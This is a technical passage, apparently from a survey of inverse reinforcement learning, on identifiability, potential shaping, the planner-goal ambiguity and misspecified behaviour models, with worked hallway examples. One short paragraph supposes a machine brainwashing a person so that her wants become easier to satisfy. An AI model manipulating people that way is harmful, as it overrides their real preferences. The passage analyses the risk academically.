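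The researchers did not describe these tasks to the language models. But MuJoCo's standard reward functions have been public for years, and a language model may well identify a humanoid from its list of joint angles and reproduce the usual reward from its training data. Sapora and colleagues added three new levels to another test environment, a set of mazes, to reduce this problem. If an agent has an unfamiliar goal, what the language model has learned about common goals could just as easily mislead the search.

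In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent goals in the form of games. The games took place in a simulated world where players launch a ball at bins, boxes, portals and conveyor belts. Each player described their game, assigned points, and recorded at least six attempts at it. One player gave 5 points for getting the ball over the conveyors without touching the portal, 10 for landing it in the top bin, and −5 for hitting the portal. The study collected 394 usable goals. A language model translated them into a small programming language, with terms for things that must happen once, at the end or in a given order, and the researchers corrected the translations.

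For 354 of the goals, they then tried to work out from the shots alone which game a player had been playing. Each attempt is a single launch with 100 possible power levels and 360 possible angles, so they could simulate all 36,000 shots under every program without using RL. They spread each shot's score over neighbouring shots, since a near miss also suggests what someone was aiming for, and turned the scores into probabilities with a Boltzmann formula. They predicted the goal with the highest likelihood.

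The method chose among two to eight candidate games for the same level and did substantially better than chance with every number of candidates, though the researchers call it far from perfect. On withheld games, the correct program made a player's shot, on average, only about 2.4 times as probable as firing at random would. Six or more such shots provide useful but limited evidence. Some players may also have been demonstrating a range of outcomes instead of trying to score the most points. The method chooses only among programs that people had already written, and using the shots to search for a new program remains to be done.

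### What a wide goal space costs

A wider space of goals is more likely to contain the right one, but finding it takes more data. Abbeel and Ng prove a bound on how many demonstrations are enough for a learner to perform almost as well as the expert. If the gap between them may be at most a tenth of the largest possible reward, with 95 per cent confidence, about 1,750 demonstrations are enough for two features and about 100,000 for 64. These are worst-case figures, and in their grid with 64 features, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert. It needed even fewer when they specified which features had any reward attached. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the error in matching feature totals grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which makes large sets of features less of a problem.

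A large space also contains more goals that fit by accident. Suppose a wrong goal has one chance in a thousand of fitting a given record as well as the true goal does. Four candidates are unlikely to include such a goal, but a million will include about a thousand. More data makes accidental fits less likely. The problem is especially severe when the goals are programs. Ten visits to the hallway, with three possible endings each, can turn out in only 59,049 ways, and a programming language can express far more goals than that.

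The Google Maps model has a very large goal space, with 360 million weights. Its 110 million training trips covered at most about 11 billion road segments, or roughly 30 per weight. Since traffic concentrates on main roads, many quiet streets must have had far fewer. The engineers started each street's own weight at zero and penalised any departure from it, so a street gets its own reward only if the trips provide some evidence for one.

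They tested on later trips, which exposes many accidental fits, but only those that fail on the same roads. When they used a model trained in one region to predict routes in another, its accuracy dropped. They see this as a sign that drivers' preferences differ from place to place. It could also mean that each model had learned quirks of the local roads and maps that have little to do with what drivers want.

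## Why several goals can fit equally well

More data will eventually rule out a goal that fits by accident, but it can't separate two goals that predict exactly the same behaviour. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one goal. To study it on its own, we assume the observer has the right behaviour model, knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and has watched the visitor long enough to know her choice probabilities exactly.

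### Constants and scale

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, as wanting nothing did earlier. In a problem that never ends, any constant will do. In the hallway the constant has to be zero, because a visit ends after one or two actions and a bonus of 1 per action would favour the longer route. A goal that gives the same positive reward for the agent's usual action in every state, and nothing for any other action, will also fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, conclude that very little can be said about the reward function of an agent that always takes the best action.

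An agent whose mistakes follow Boltzmann choice reveals more about its goal than one that never errs. Its recorded choices can be evidence against the constant goal, and the odds between two actions show how far apart their values are. If the visitor goes right on 85.8 per cent of visits and $\beta = 2$, going right must be worth 0.9 more to her than going left. But as Rawat and Rust point out, the choice probabilities reveal only the differences between the values of actions in the same state, not the values themselves.

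The observer needs to know $\beta$ to work out even those differences, because of the trade-off described earlier between $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards. The observer therefore can't tell from two people's visits which of them wants the book more.

### Potential shaping

Suppose that $\beta$ is known. A whole family of goals still fits equally well. To construct it, give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, with 0 for the end of a visit, and change the rewards to

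$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent reaches to its reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole visit these terms cancel, because the potential added when the visitor reaches the hallway is subtracted when she leaves it. Only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, whichever way she goes, so the new action values are $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Since all the actions in a state shift by the same amount, the Boltzmann probabilities don't change, whether the observer uses ordinary or soft values.

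In the hallway example, take the goal of wanting only the book and give the hallway a potential of 1. Going right now pays 0.9, going on to the book pays 0, turning back pays −1, and going left still pays 0. With $\beta=2$ and ordinary values, the two goals compare as follows:

| | Wants the book | Shaped version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "left" | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for "right" | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward for "on" | 1 | 0 |
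| Reward for "back" | 0 | −1 |
| Probability of "right" | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| Probability of "on", once in the hallway | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Probability of "right" if the hallway is blocked | 0.5 | 0.858 |

The last row covers a day when the hallway is blocked, so going right leads nowhere and ends the visit. A visitor who wants the book has no reason to prefer either direction that day. A visitor with the shaped reward still gets 0.9 for going right, so she keeps going right on 86 per cent of visits. The observer could not have used any record of ordinary visits to predict which behaviour would occur.

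*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) derives this formula for designing rewards rather than inferring them. Engineers often add bonuses to a reward function to speed up training, but sometimes the agent learns to collect the bonuses instead of reaching the target. An agent with a bonus for each step towards the target, for instance, might walk in circles. If the bonus is a difference in potential, a circle earns nothing extra, because the agent ends up at the potential it started from. Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses never change which policies are best, and that no other kind is safe unless one knows more about the MDP. This also means that an observer trying to infer the reward can't detect a potential from the behaviour.

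The shaped goal gives the wrong prediction for the blocked hallway because it rewards *choosing* to go right. If it instead gave a reward of 0.9 for *arriving* in the hallway, going right would bring no reward when the hallway was blocked, and the prediction would be correct. On ordinary visits, going right always leads to the hallway, so the observer can't tell which of the two is rewarded. The AIRL method described earlier has a second network that is meant to absorb the potential, but its guarantee holds only in restricted cases.

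Cao and colleagues prove that, for soft-optimal agents, shaping is the only ambiguity left. For any choice of state values $v(s)$, exactly one reward function fits the observed policy $\pi$:

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Several goals can fit equally well because there are more unknown rewards than independent numbers in the policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one per state. The hallway example has four rewards and two observed probabilities.

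Recent work confirms that this ambiguity comes from the problem itself, not the choice of algorithm. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same policy, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator can tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. It also allows for a second source of ambiguity, since any reward can be assigned to situations the agent never reaches, such as being in a locked cellar of a building it visits.

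### The goal of doing exactly what was done

If we set $v$ to zero everywhere in the formula, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, divided by $\beta$. The visitor from the previous section goes right on 80 per cent of visits and, once in the hallway, goes on to the book 90 per cent of the time. With $\beta=2$, her rewards are −0.11 for going right, −0.80 for going left, −0.05 for going on and −1.15 for turning back. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly, but they only restate it in the form of a goal. Every state is worth exactly 0, so she never has to think ahead.

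It is possible to construct a goal that fits the behaviour of anything that acts. Rohin Shah gives a simple method in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, the utility is 1 at each step where the agent does what that policy would do, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises this utility perfectly. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

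Shah was answering an argument about very intelligent AI. According to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent whose preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if it maximised the average of some utility function. Some people inferred that a superintelligent system must therefore pursue a goal, which would be dangerous if the goal were slightly wrong. Shah accepts that such a system would look like a maximiser, but so does the twitching robot, and nobody thinks that the robot has a goal. He argues that one needs further facts about the system, or about the people who build it, before inferring that it has a goal. He doesn't claim that anyone would build a highly intelligent system that twitches.

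The observer therefore has to rule out some goals in advance to learn anything about the agent. Shah mentions utility functions that depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, which can't reward twitching in itself. He adds that these can't express everything we care about. They don't remove the ambiguity in the hallway either. Suppose rewards depend only on where the visitor is or what she leaves with. She may want the book, or she may enjoy the hallway (0.9), hate leaving with nothing (−1) and care about neither the book nor the snack. Both goals predict the same visits. The predictions would differ if the entrance had a third door through which she could leave at once with nothing. She would use it on 12 per cent of visits if she wanted the book, and on 2 per cent if she hated leaving with nothing.

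Another option is to prefer simple goals. Shah expects a system with an explicit utility function to behave as if it had a goal most of the time, because a function that someone has written down is probably fairly simple. In the hallway, a simplicity prior favours wanting the book, which needs one non-zero reward, over the shaped version, which needs two. This is often sensible, but if the visitor has the more complicated goal, observing more ordinary visits will not correct the prior.

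The observer can also require the same goal to explain behaviour in more than one environment. Of these restrictions, only this one lets the observer use new behaviour to choose between the goals. The log-probability goal implies that the visitor will still go right on 80 per cent of visits when the hallway is blocked, which the observer can test. The observer has to derive this prediction before seeing the result, because afterwards they could write a new trivial goal that fits both situations.

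### Assuming that one action's reward is known

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by choosing an "anchor" action in each state and treating its reward as known. These $n$ assumed rewards fix the $n$ free numbers, which determines the rest of the rewards. The observer did this in the previous section by assuming that walking to the right has no reward of its own and that leaving with nothing is worth 0. The values calculated from the visitor's percentages, 1.10 for the book and 0.34 for the snack, depend on both assumptions.

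Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong one won't show up as a poor fit. Suppose that the visitor finds it embarrassing to turn back, and that this is worth −1 to her. The same percentages then give quite different goals:

| Assumption | Book | Snack | Probability of "right" if the hallway is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" and "back" both worth 0 | 1.10 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
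| "Right" worth 0, "back" worth −1 | 0.10 | −0.56 | 0.75 |

In one row she likes the snack, and in the other she avoids it. Both rows match her ordinary visits exactly.

How far to trust an anchor depends on the case. The study of serialised fiction described earlier assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero, which seems reasonable for a reader who then does something else. The same assumption would be harder to defend for someone leaving a job. Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 alternative by van der Laan and colleagues, in which the observer needs to know only that a particular policy earns zero reward on average in every state. This still requires some knowledge of the rewards, but less than knowing one action's reward exactly.

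If the whole reward function is known, the observer can use the agent's behaviour to infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assume that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and that nothing else matters. They can then use the direction of each serve to infer how the player *believes* it will affect the chance of winning, though they must also make assumptions about the form those beliefs take. In most IRL, the observer assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct and infers the goal.

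### Watching the agent somewhere else

A better-founded remedy is to watch the same agent in a second environment, which in the hallway example only requires blocking the hallway. On ordinary visits, the visitor's choice at the entrance depends on the immediate rewards of going left and right and on what the hallway is worth to her. When the hallway is blocked, only the immediate rewards matter. The observer can therefore infer what the hallway is worth by comparing her behaviour on the two kinds of visit, and then infer the rewards inside it from what she does there.

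One number remains undetermined, because the observer could add the same amount to the rewards for both "left" and "right". The person being observed chooses once at the entrance and never returns to it, so the extra amount can't affect her behaviour. It would matter only in a building where she could return to the entrance.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result that if two agents have the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies together determine the rewards up to a constant, provided that the two problems differ enough. Each environment has its own unknown state values, which makes $2n$ unknowns, but the two policies give $nk$ equations relating them. If no reward function fits both agents, the observer learns that the agents want different things or that some other assumption is wrong.

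*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two agents' situations to differ enough to identify their shared goal, and another for three agents. In effect, any change to the rewards that leaves behaviour the same in both environments must be a constant. The paper also treats the case of two agents in the same environment who differ only in patience. In the hallway, someone with a discount factor of 0.5 who wanted the book would go right on 73 per cent of visits, while someone with the shaped reward would still go right on 86 per cent. To use this comparison, the observer has to find two people with the same goal and know how patient each is.

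A deadline can help an observer identify rewards in the same way as a second environment. If the building is about to close and the visitor has time for only one step, her choice shows what going left and going right are worth in themselves, just as it does when the hallway is blocked. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies which MDPs allow an observer to recover the rewards from such time-limited behaviour. Cao and colleagues restate its result and extend it to environments with chance. The rewards must stay the same over time, and the observer must know the deadline and the value of ending in each state. The agent's possible movements must also be varied enough. In an environment without chance, it is sufficient that the agent can stay put in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, and that the deadline is at least $d+1$ steps away.

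The method fails when an agent must alternate strictly between two kinds of state. For example, a night guard may be able to choose his route but always spend one hour indoors and the next outdoors. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, the observer could add 9 to the reward for every indoor hour and subtract 10 from the reward for every outdoor hour without changing the guard's behaviour. Each indoor bonus would cancel the discounted penalty for the next hour. The observer can therefore find out which corridors the guard prefers, but not whether he would rather be inside.

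### Experiments that the observer designs

An observer who can set the tasks can narrow down the possible goals much further. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes differences between reward functions that a suitable experiment would reveal from those that no experiment could, which it treats as superficial. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how few experiments are needed. They assume that a person has the same private rewards in every task, such as a driver's concern for pedestrians, and that each task adds its own rewards, which the observer knows and can set.

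In one experiment, the person can either stay in each state for good or move to a reference state worth 0. If she stays, her private reward for that state plus the observer's added reward must be at least 0, and if she leaves, the sum must be at most 0. The observer then raises or lowers the added reward and repeats the task, halving the range of possible values each time. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 0.01. The number of states makes no difference, because each task tests every state at once.

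This depends on a person who never makes mistakes and an observer who can rearrange the world freely. If the observer cannot choose the tasks, it may be impossible to identify the rewards, because the same task might come up every day. But then a machine that acts on the person's behalf can copy what she did the first time. Amin and colleagues show that, even if an adversary picks the tasks, such a machine needs at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ corrections, where $d$ is the number of unknown rewards and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss. In the worst case, every method needs at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ corrections.

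### When the data run out

All of this assumed that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. When the observer has only a limited record of behaviour, two environments can meet the mathematical condition for identifying the reward and still be useless for it in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a good state, a bad state and two actions. In one environment, the actions have no effect on where the agent goes next. In the other, one action has a tiny effect in one of the states. The pair meets the condition however small that effect is.

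Suppose the observer gets the goal backwards and concludes that the agent's goal is to reach the bad state. In the first environment this fits perfectly, because an agent that can't influence anything behaves the same whatever its goal. In the second it fits almost perfectly, and the observer would notice the error only with enough data to detect a very slight preference for one action. But in a third environment, where the agent's actions do control where it goes, an agent with the inferred goal will leave the good state whenever it can.

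Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are, based on the angles between the sets of reward adjustments that behaviour in each one cannot reveal. If the environments are different enough, given the accuracy of the data, a reward function learned from two experts will work nearly as well as the true one under any transition probabilities. With a single expert, they can guarantee this only for small changes to the environment. This at least justifies using a fitted goal after such changes, so a route model for Pittsburgh should still work when there are a few roadworks.

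*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the newest work, covers how to choose environments when demonstrations are expensive. An observer has a fixed list of environments. For example, a robotics laboratory might have one for each combination of weight and friction, and changing these costs little compared with a skilled operator's time. The observer watches the expert in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward function. After that, it takes each demonstration from the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

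They measure that information by how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a small change in the reward. If the policy wouldn't respond, as with potential shaping, no amount of data from that environment will help. For other changes, the loss from acting on the learned reward falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, however many environments are on the list. In an environment that isn't on the list, some error may remain permanently if none of the listed environments reveals the relevant part of the reward. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with as little as one-fifth of the demonstrations the alternatives needed.

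The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known $\beta$. Researchers can perhaps come close to these conditions in a laboratory. Someone studying taxi drivers can't alter the road network between trips, so they have to wait for a change such as a bridge closure.

### Reporting every goal that fits

An observer who can't remove the ambiguity can report the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described this set in 2000 as a step towards choosing one member of it. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) treat the whole set as the answer and leave the choice for later. They assume that the expert takes only optimal actions. The set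 then consists of every combination of a potential and a penalty, of any size, on the actions that the expert never takes.

They also work out how much data it takes to estimate the set. Their observer can ask what the expert would do in any state, and can try any action there to see what happens. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, tasks of $H$ steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the number of samples needed is of order

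$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+S\Big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable error in any reward and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. In the worst case no method can do better, and sampling every state and action equally often comes close to this figure. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as much.

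A small error in the transition probabilities changes the set of goals that fit only slightly. Metelli and colleagues show that this is no longer true under some common restrictions on goals, including the rule that rewards may depend only on the state. In an example similar to theirs, a lift has two buttons. One takes the visitor to the café or the garden with equal probability, and the other, which she always presses, takes her to the café 50.5 per cent of the time. If only the destination matters to her, she must like the café at least as much as the garden. An observer who estimates the 50.5 per cent as 49.5 will conclude that she likes the garden at least as much as the café. Without the restriction, the observer would also have allowed for the possibility that she likes the button. A restriction that makes the inferred goal more informative can therefore also make it more sensitive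 to estimation errors.

Reporting the whole set of goals that fit is most useful when they all give the same answer to the question at hand. Rawat and Rust cite two papers, by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and by van der Laan and colleagues (2026), which show that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every goal that fits. In the hallway example, suppose that rewards are measured in pounds and the building starts to pay visitors 50p for taking the snack. Both the visitor who wants the book and the one with the shaped reward will now go right on 69 per cent of visits. The potentials still cancel because the payment changes a reward by a known amount and does not change the transition probabilities.

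Her response to the payment would even settle the question of scale. If the book were worth £2 to her and $\beta$ were 1, she would go right on 79 per cent of visits.

Blocking the hallway changes the transition probabilities, so the goals that fit her ordinary visits now lead to different predictions. If $\beta$ is 2 and every reward is between $-1$ and $1$, the predicted probability that she goes right ranges from 50 to 86 per cent, with the book-seeking goal at one end and its shaped version at the other.

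## Telling goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the visitor's goal leads to her actions. In practice the observer has to guess this too, and a wrong guess can lead to inferring the opposite of what she wants.

A second woman dislikes the book, with a reward of −1, and is perverse. She works out which course would be worst for her and takes it as reliably as the book-lover takes the best one. Going on to the book is worth −1 to her, and the hallway, judged by the worst she can do there, is worth −0.9 from the entrance. With $\beta=-2$ instead of the book-lover's 2, she goes right on 85.8 per cent of visits and on to the book 88.1 per cent of the time, exactly as the book-lover does.

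Blocking the hallway distinguished the book-lover from the visitor with the shaped reward, but it doesn't distinguish the sensible woman from the perverse one, because both then go right half the time. In any building, a perverse chooser behaves the same way as a sensible one with the opposite tastes. Nobody would take perversity seriously as an explanation, but no record of visits can rule it out, so the observer must be rejecting it for some other reason.

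### Behaviour as a planner plus a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this puzzle as a theorem. They model a person as a pair consisting of a reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1, and a *planner* $b$. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, and it contains everything about how the person reasons, including biases. A pair is *compatible* with the person's policy $\pi$ if $b(R)=\pi$.

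They also assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ exactly. Watching longer would not help, because the observer can predict every action and only has to split the policy into its two parts.

Their first result is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, then, behaviour cannot rule out any goal. Potential shaping left one free number per state, and observing behaviour in a second environment could remove nearly all of that ambiguity. A second environment need not help here, because an unknown planner could do anything there too.

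A machine that acted on the person's behalf could do a lot of harm in this position. The *regret* of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy, judged by the person's true goal:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R$$

Whatever the machine does, its regrets under any goal $R$ and the opposite goal, $-R$, add up to the gap between the best and worst possible totals under $R$, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. If the machine can fetch the visitor either the book or the snack, and she values one at 1 and the other at −1, the worst possible regret is 2. A machine that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1, and no other rule can guarantee less.

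That is the worst case across possible goals. A machine with some information suggesting that she likes the book can do better on average, but that information has to come from something other than her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Theorems of this kind usually matter little once one prefers simple hypotheses. Any finite list of numbers can continue in endless ways, but most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. So the observer might apply Solomonoff's prior to pairs of planner and reward function, measuring each pair by the length of the shortest program that writes out both.

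Armstrong and Mindermann show that this prior fails to exclude some absurd pairs, which they call degenerate:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the goal is | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else |

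The middle row is the goal of doing exactly what was done, from the previous section. All three pairs are simple because each can be built from the simplest compatible pair. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces $\pi$, and a few more instructions turn $\pi$ into any of the pairs in the table. Each is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most those few instructions. This holds in any programming language that can express those instructions briefly. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair has a one-letter name and everything else is long, but that would assume the answer in advance.

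The perverse woman remains a possible explanation for a similar reason. Adding a minus sign to both the planner and the reward function turns any pair into its opposite. If that takes five extra bits, the prior odds between a pair and its opposite are at most 32 to 1. Both pairs make the observed behaviour equally likely, so more data won't change those odds.

The prior would still work reasonably well if the true pair were among the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, on informal grounds, that it isn't. They argue that human error is intricate. In one experiment, people offered different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people has to include such details and classify them as errors, but people disagree about what counts as an error. In another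 experiment, participants gave different answers about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the pair with the empty goal, since it takes no longer to run than $\pi$ itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the goal fails because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial goal. Requiring the two to be equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but a hybrid could still meet that requirement by ignoring the goal and acting from habit in some states, and greedily pursuing a reward for the usual action in the others.

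Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning, which observation alone can't supply. In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob, who is betting very confidently, can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. She calls, which is consistent with two goals that are opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the cards, or she may be in love with him, have judged from his manner that he does have them, and want him to win.

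If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. But we would have to trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really is that, and nothing in a brain is labelled. Most of us would settle the matter by watching Alice when she knows Bob's hand, but this relies on normative assumptions that we hardly notice.

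The division of behaviour into goals and mistakes also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose a machine brainwashes the book-lover, who from then on always goes left for the snack. Everything she does fits two readings. Either she is rational throughout and the brainwashing changed what she wants, or she still wants the book and the brainwashing damaged her ability to plan. A machine that gives even a small probability to the first reading might brainwash her if the new wants are much easier to satisfy.

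### Does the argument prove too much?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, has replied that Occam's razor may be sufficient. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and that split has degenerate rivals too. One rival starts with an empty universe and has a single law, which is that exactly the observed events then happen. This theory is hardly longer than the simplest description of those events. If such rivals discredited the razor for inferring preferences, they would discredit it for physics as well.

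His more specific objection is that the shortest way to write the degenerate pairs may be to include the true pair. The first pair in the table has to spell out $\pi$. If the shortest way to do so is "work out what someone with these biases would do to get these things", then the true pair is the simplest, and each degenerate pair is the true pair with something added. The proof doesn't rule this out. The intricacy of human error doesn't count against it either, because even a very long true pair can be the shortest way to produce such intricate behaviour.

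Armstrong has answered that the true pair determines both the behaviour and which actions are mistakes. For example, it counts paying more for chocolate after reading out a high number as a bias, but not paying more because the chocolate is better. The true pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both the behaviour and the list of mistakes. That program will be longer than one for the behaviour alone unless there is an easy way to derive the list from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo thinks this assumes what it needs to show, and he seems to be right on this point. The shortest description of a chess player's moves might be "she looks for the best move but overlooks knights", which would already identify her mistakes.

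The sign flip is harder for him to deal with. He compares it to the pointless complications one can add to any theory, which Occam's razor would remove. But neither version here is plainly the more complicated one, since "get as much of $R$ as possible" and "get as little of $-R$ as possible" are almost the same length. In physics, the choice between two such versions wouldn't matter as long as they made the same predictions, but a machine that set out to maximise $-R$ would do the opposite of what the person wants.

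Others have suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "I should be out running instead of watching this", as evidence of their goals. This works only if people mostly mean what they say, because speech is also behaviour, and a strange enough planner could produce any sentence whatever the goal. That assumption is mild, but it is the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

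Kokotajlo doesn't believe that Occam's razor is enough, partly because the shortest description of a brain may not divide into a planner and a goal. People would then have to argue about which parts to call the goal. The theorem still holds, so behaviour alone doesn't determine the goal, and simplicity gives little help in distinguishing a goal from its opposite. Apart from that ambiguity, nobody knows whether the true planner and goal are the simplest pair, because nobody can compute the lengths of the descriptions.

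The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later post on the subject, distinguishes between attributing preferences to people to predict their behaviour and doing so to satisfy those preferences. Any compatible pair will do for prediction. To satisfy people's preferences, the observer has to add assumptions, but even a small addition helps a lot. For example, assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance rules out the perverse woman. The practical question is how many more such assumptions are needed.

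### When the behaviour model is slightly wrong

Most observers assume Boltzmann choice or something like it, know that the assumption isn't quite right, and hope that the goal they infer won't be far off.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for the exact conditions under which each standard behaviour model tolerates such errors. According to the summary in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the earlier paper found that a wrong behaviour model almost always gives a wrong reward function. It also found that an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice can still correctly identify the best policies, but only if the person takes the best actions most often.

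In the hallway example, suppose a visitor values the book at 1 and the snack at 0.8. She takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random, so she goes right on 95 per cent of visits and, once in the hallway, continues to the book 95 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with $\beta=2$ will put the book at 1.47 and the snack at −0.15. That goal still recommends going right and then on to the book, so the error does no harm on ordinary visits. But when the book is out on loan, a helper who trusted the fitted goal would let her leave with nothing, although she likes the snack nearly as much as the book. The fit is wrong because the observer treats the rarity of her mistakes as a sign of how much she would lose by them, when they are equally common whether she loses a lot or a little.

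Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a behaviour model that is only slightly wrong can produce a goal that is far from the true one. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Hong and colleagues (2023) similarly found that when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

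Something similar happens with rare actions in the hallway. With $\beta=2$ and leaving with nothing worth 0, a visitor who turns back once in a thousand visits must value the book at 3.45, and one who turns back once in a million visits must value it at 6.91. So if she turns back by choice only once in a million visits, but a phone call makes her leave once in a thousand, an observer who doesn't model the calls will estimate the book's value at half of what it is to her.

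These are worst cases that someone has to search for. The same calculation gives much smaller errors when neither action is rare. If the visitor goes on to the book between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, an error of one percentage point changes the book's inferred value by about 0.06 at most. Hong and colleagues also give conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behaviour model, so a more accurate model of the person then leads to a more accurate goal.

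Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give some idea of more ordinary cases. They built random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty, and simulated agents with various biases moving around them. They inferred each agent's goal under a fixed behaviour model, planned the best route for the inferred goal, and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward that route earned:

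| Simulated agent | Observer assumes optimal choice | Observer assumes Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% |
| Boltzmann noise only | 9% | 91% |
| Short-sighted, with noise | 78% | 91% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7% | 84% |

Even a correct assumption scores less than 100 per cent, because the neural network that did the inference only approximates planning. The biases alone had almost no effect on the score of an observer who assumes optimal choice. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased agent usually still ended up on the best square, and knowing that square is enough to do well in these grids. Random mistakes lowered the score far more, as the hallway example would suggest, since a single stray visit there ruled out every sensible goal. Assuming Boltzmann choice was safer and never scored below 70 per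 cent for any of the 12 agents they tested. The biases might well matter more in harder environments, with more than one thing worth getting.

A mistake can even help the observer. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, describes someone near a hole with two prizes beyond it, one larger than the other. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so the observer learns nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so the observer can tell which one it is, but only if they know the person is optimistic.

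### Ignorance and temptation

Suppose a visitor wants the book but wrongly believes it is out on loan. She goes left every time, and an observer who assumes she knows the facts will conclude that she prefers the snack. Seeing more visits only makes the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion. To do better, the observer has to infer her beliefs as well as her preferences.

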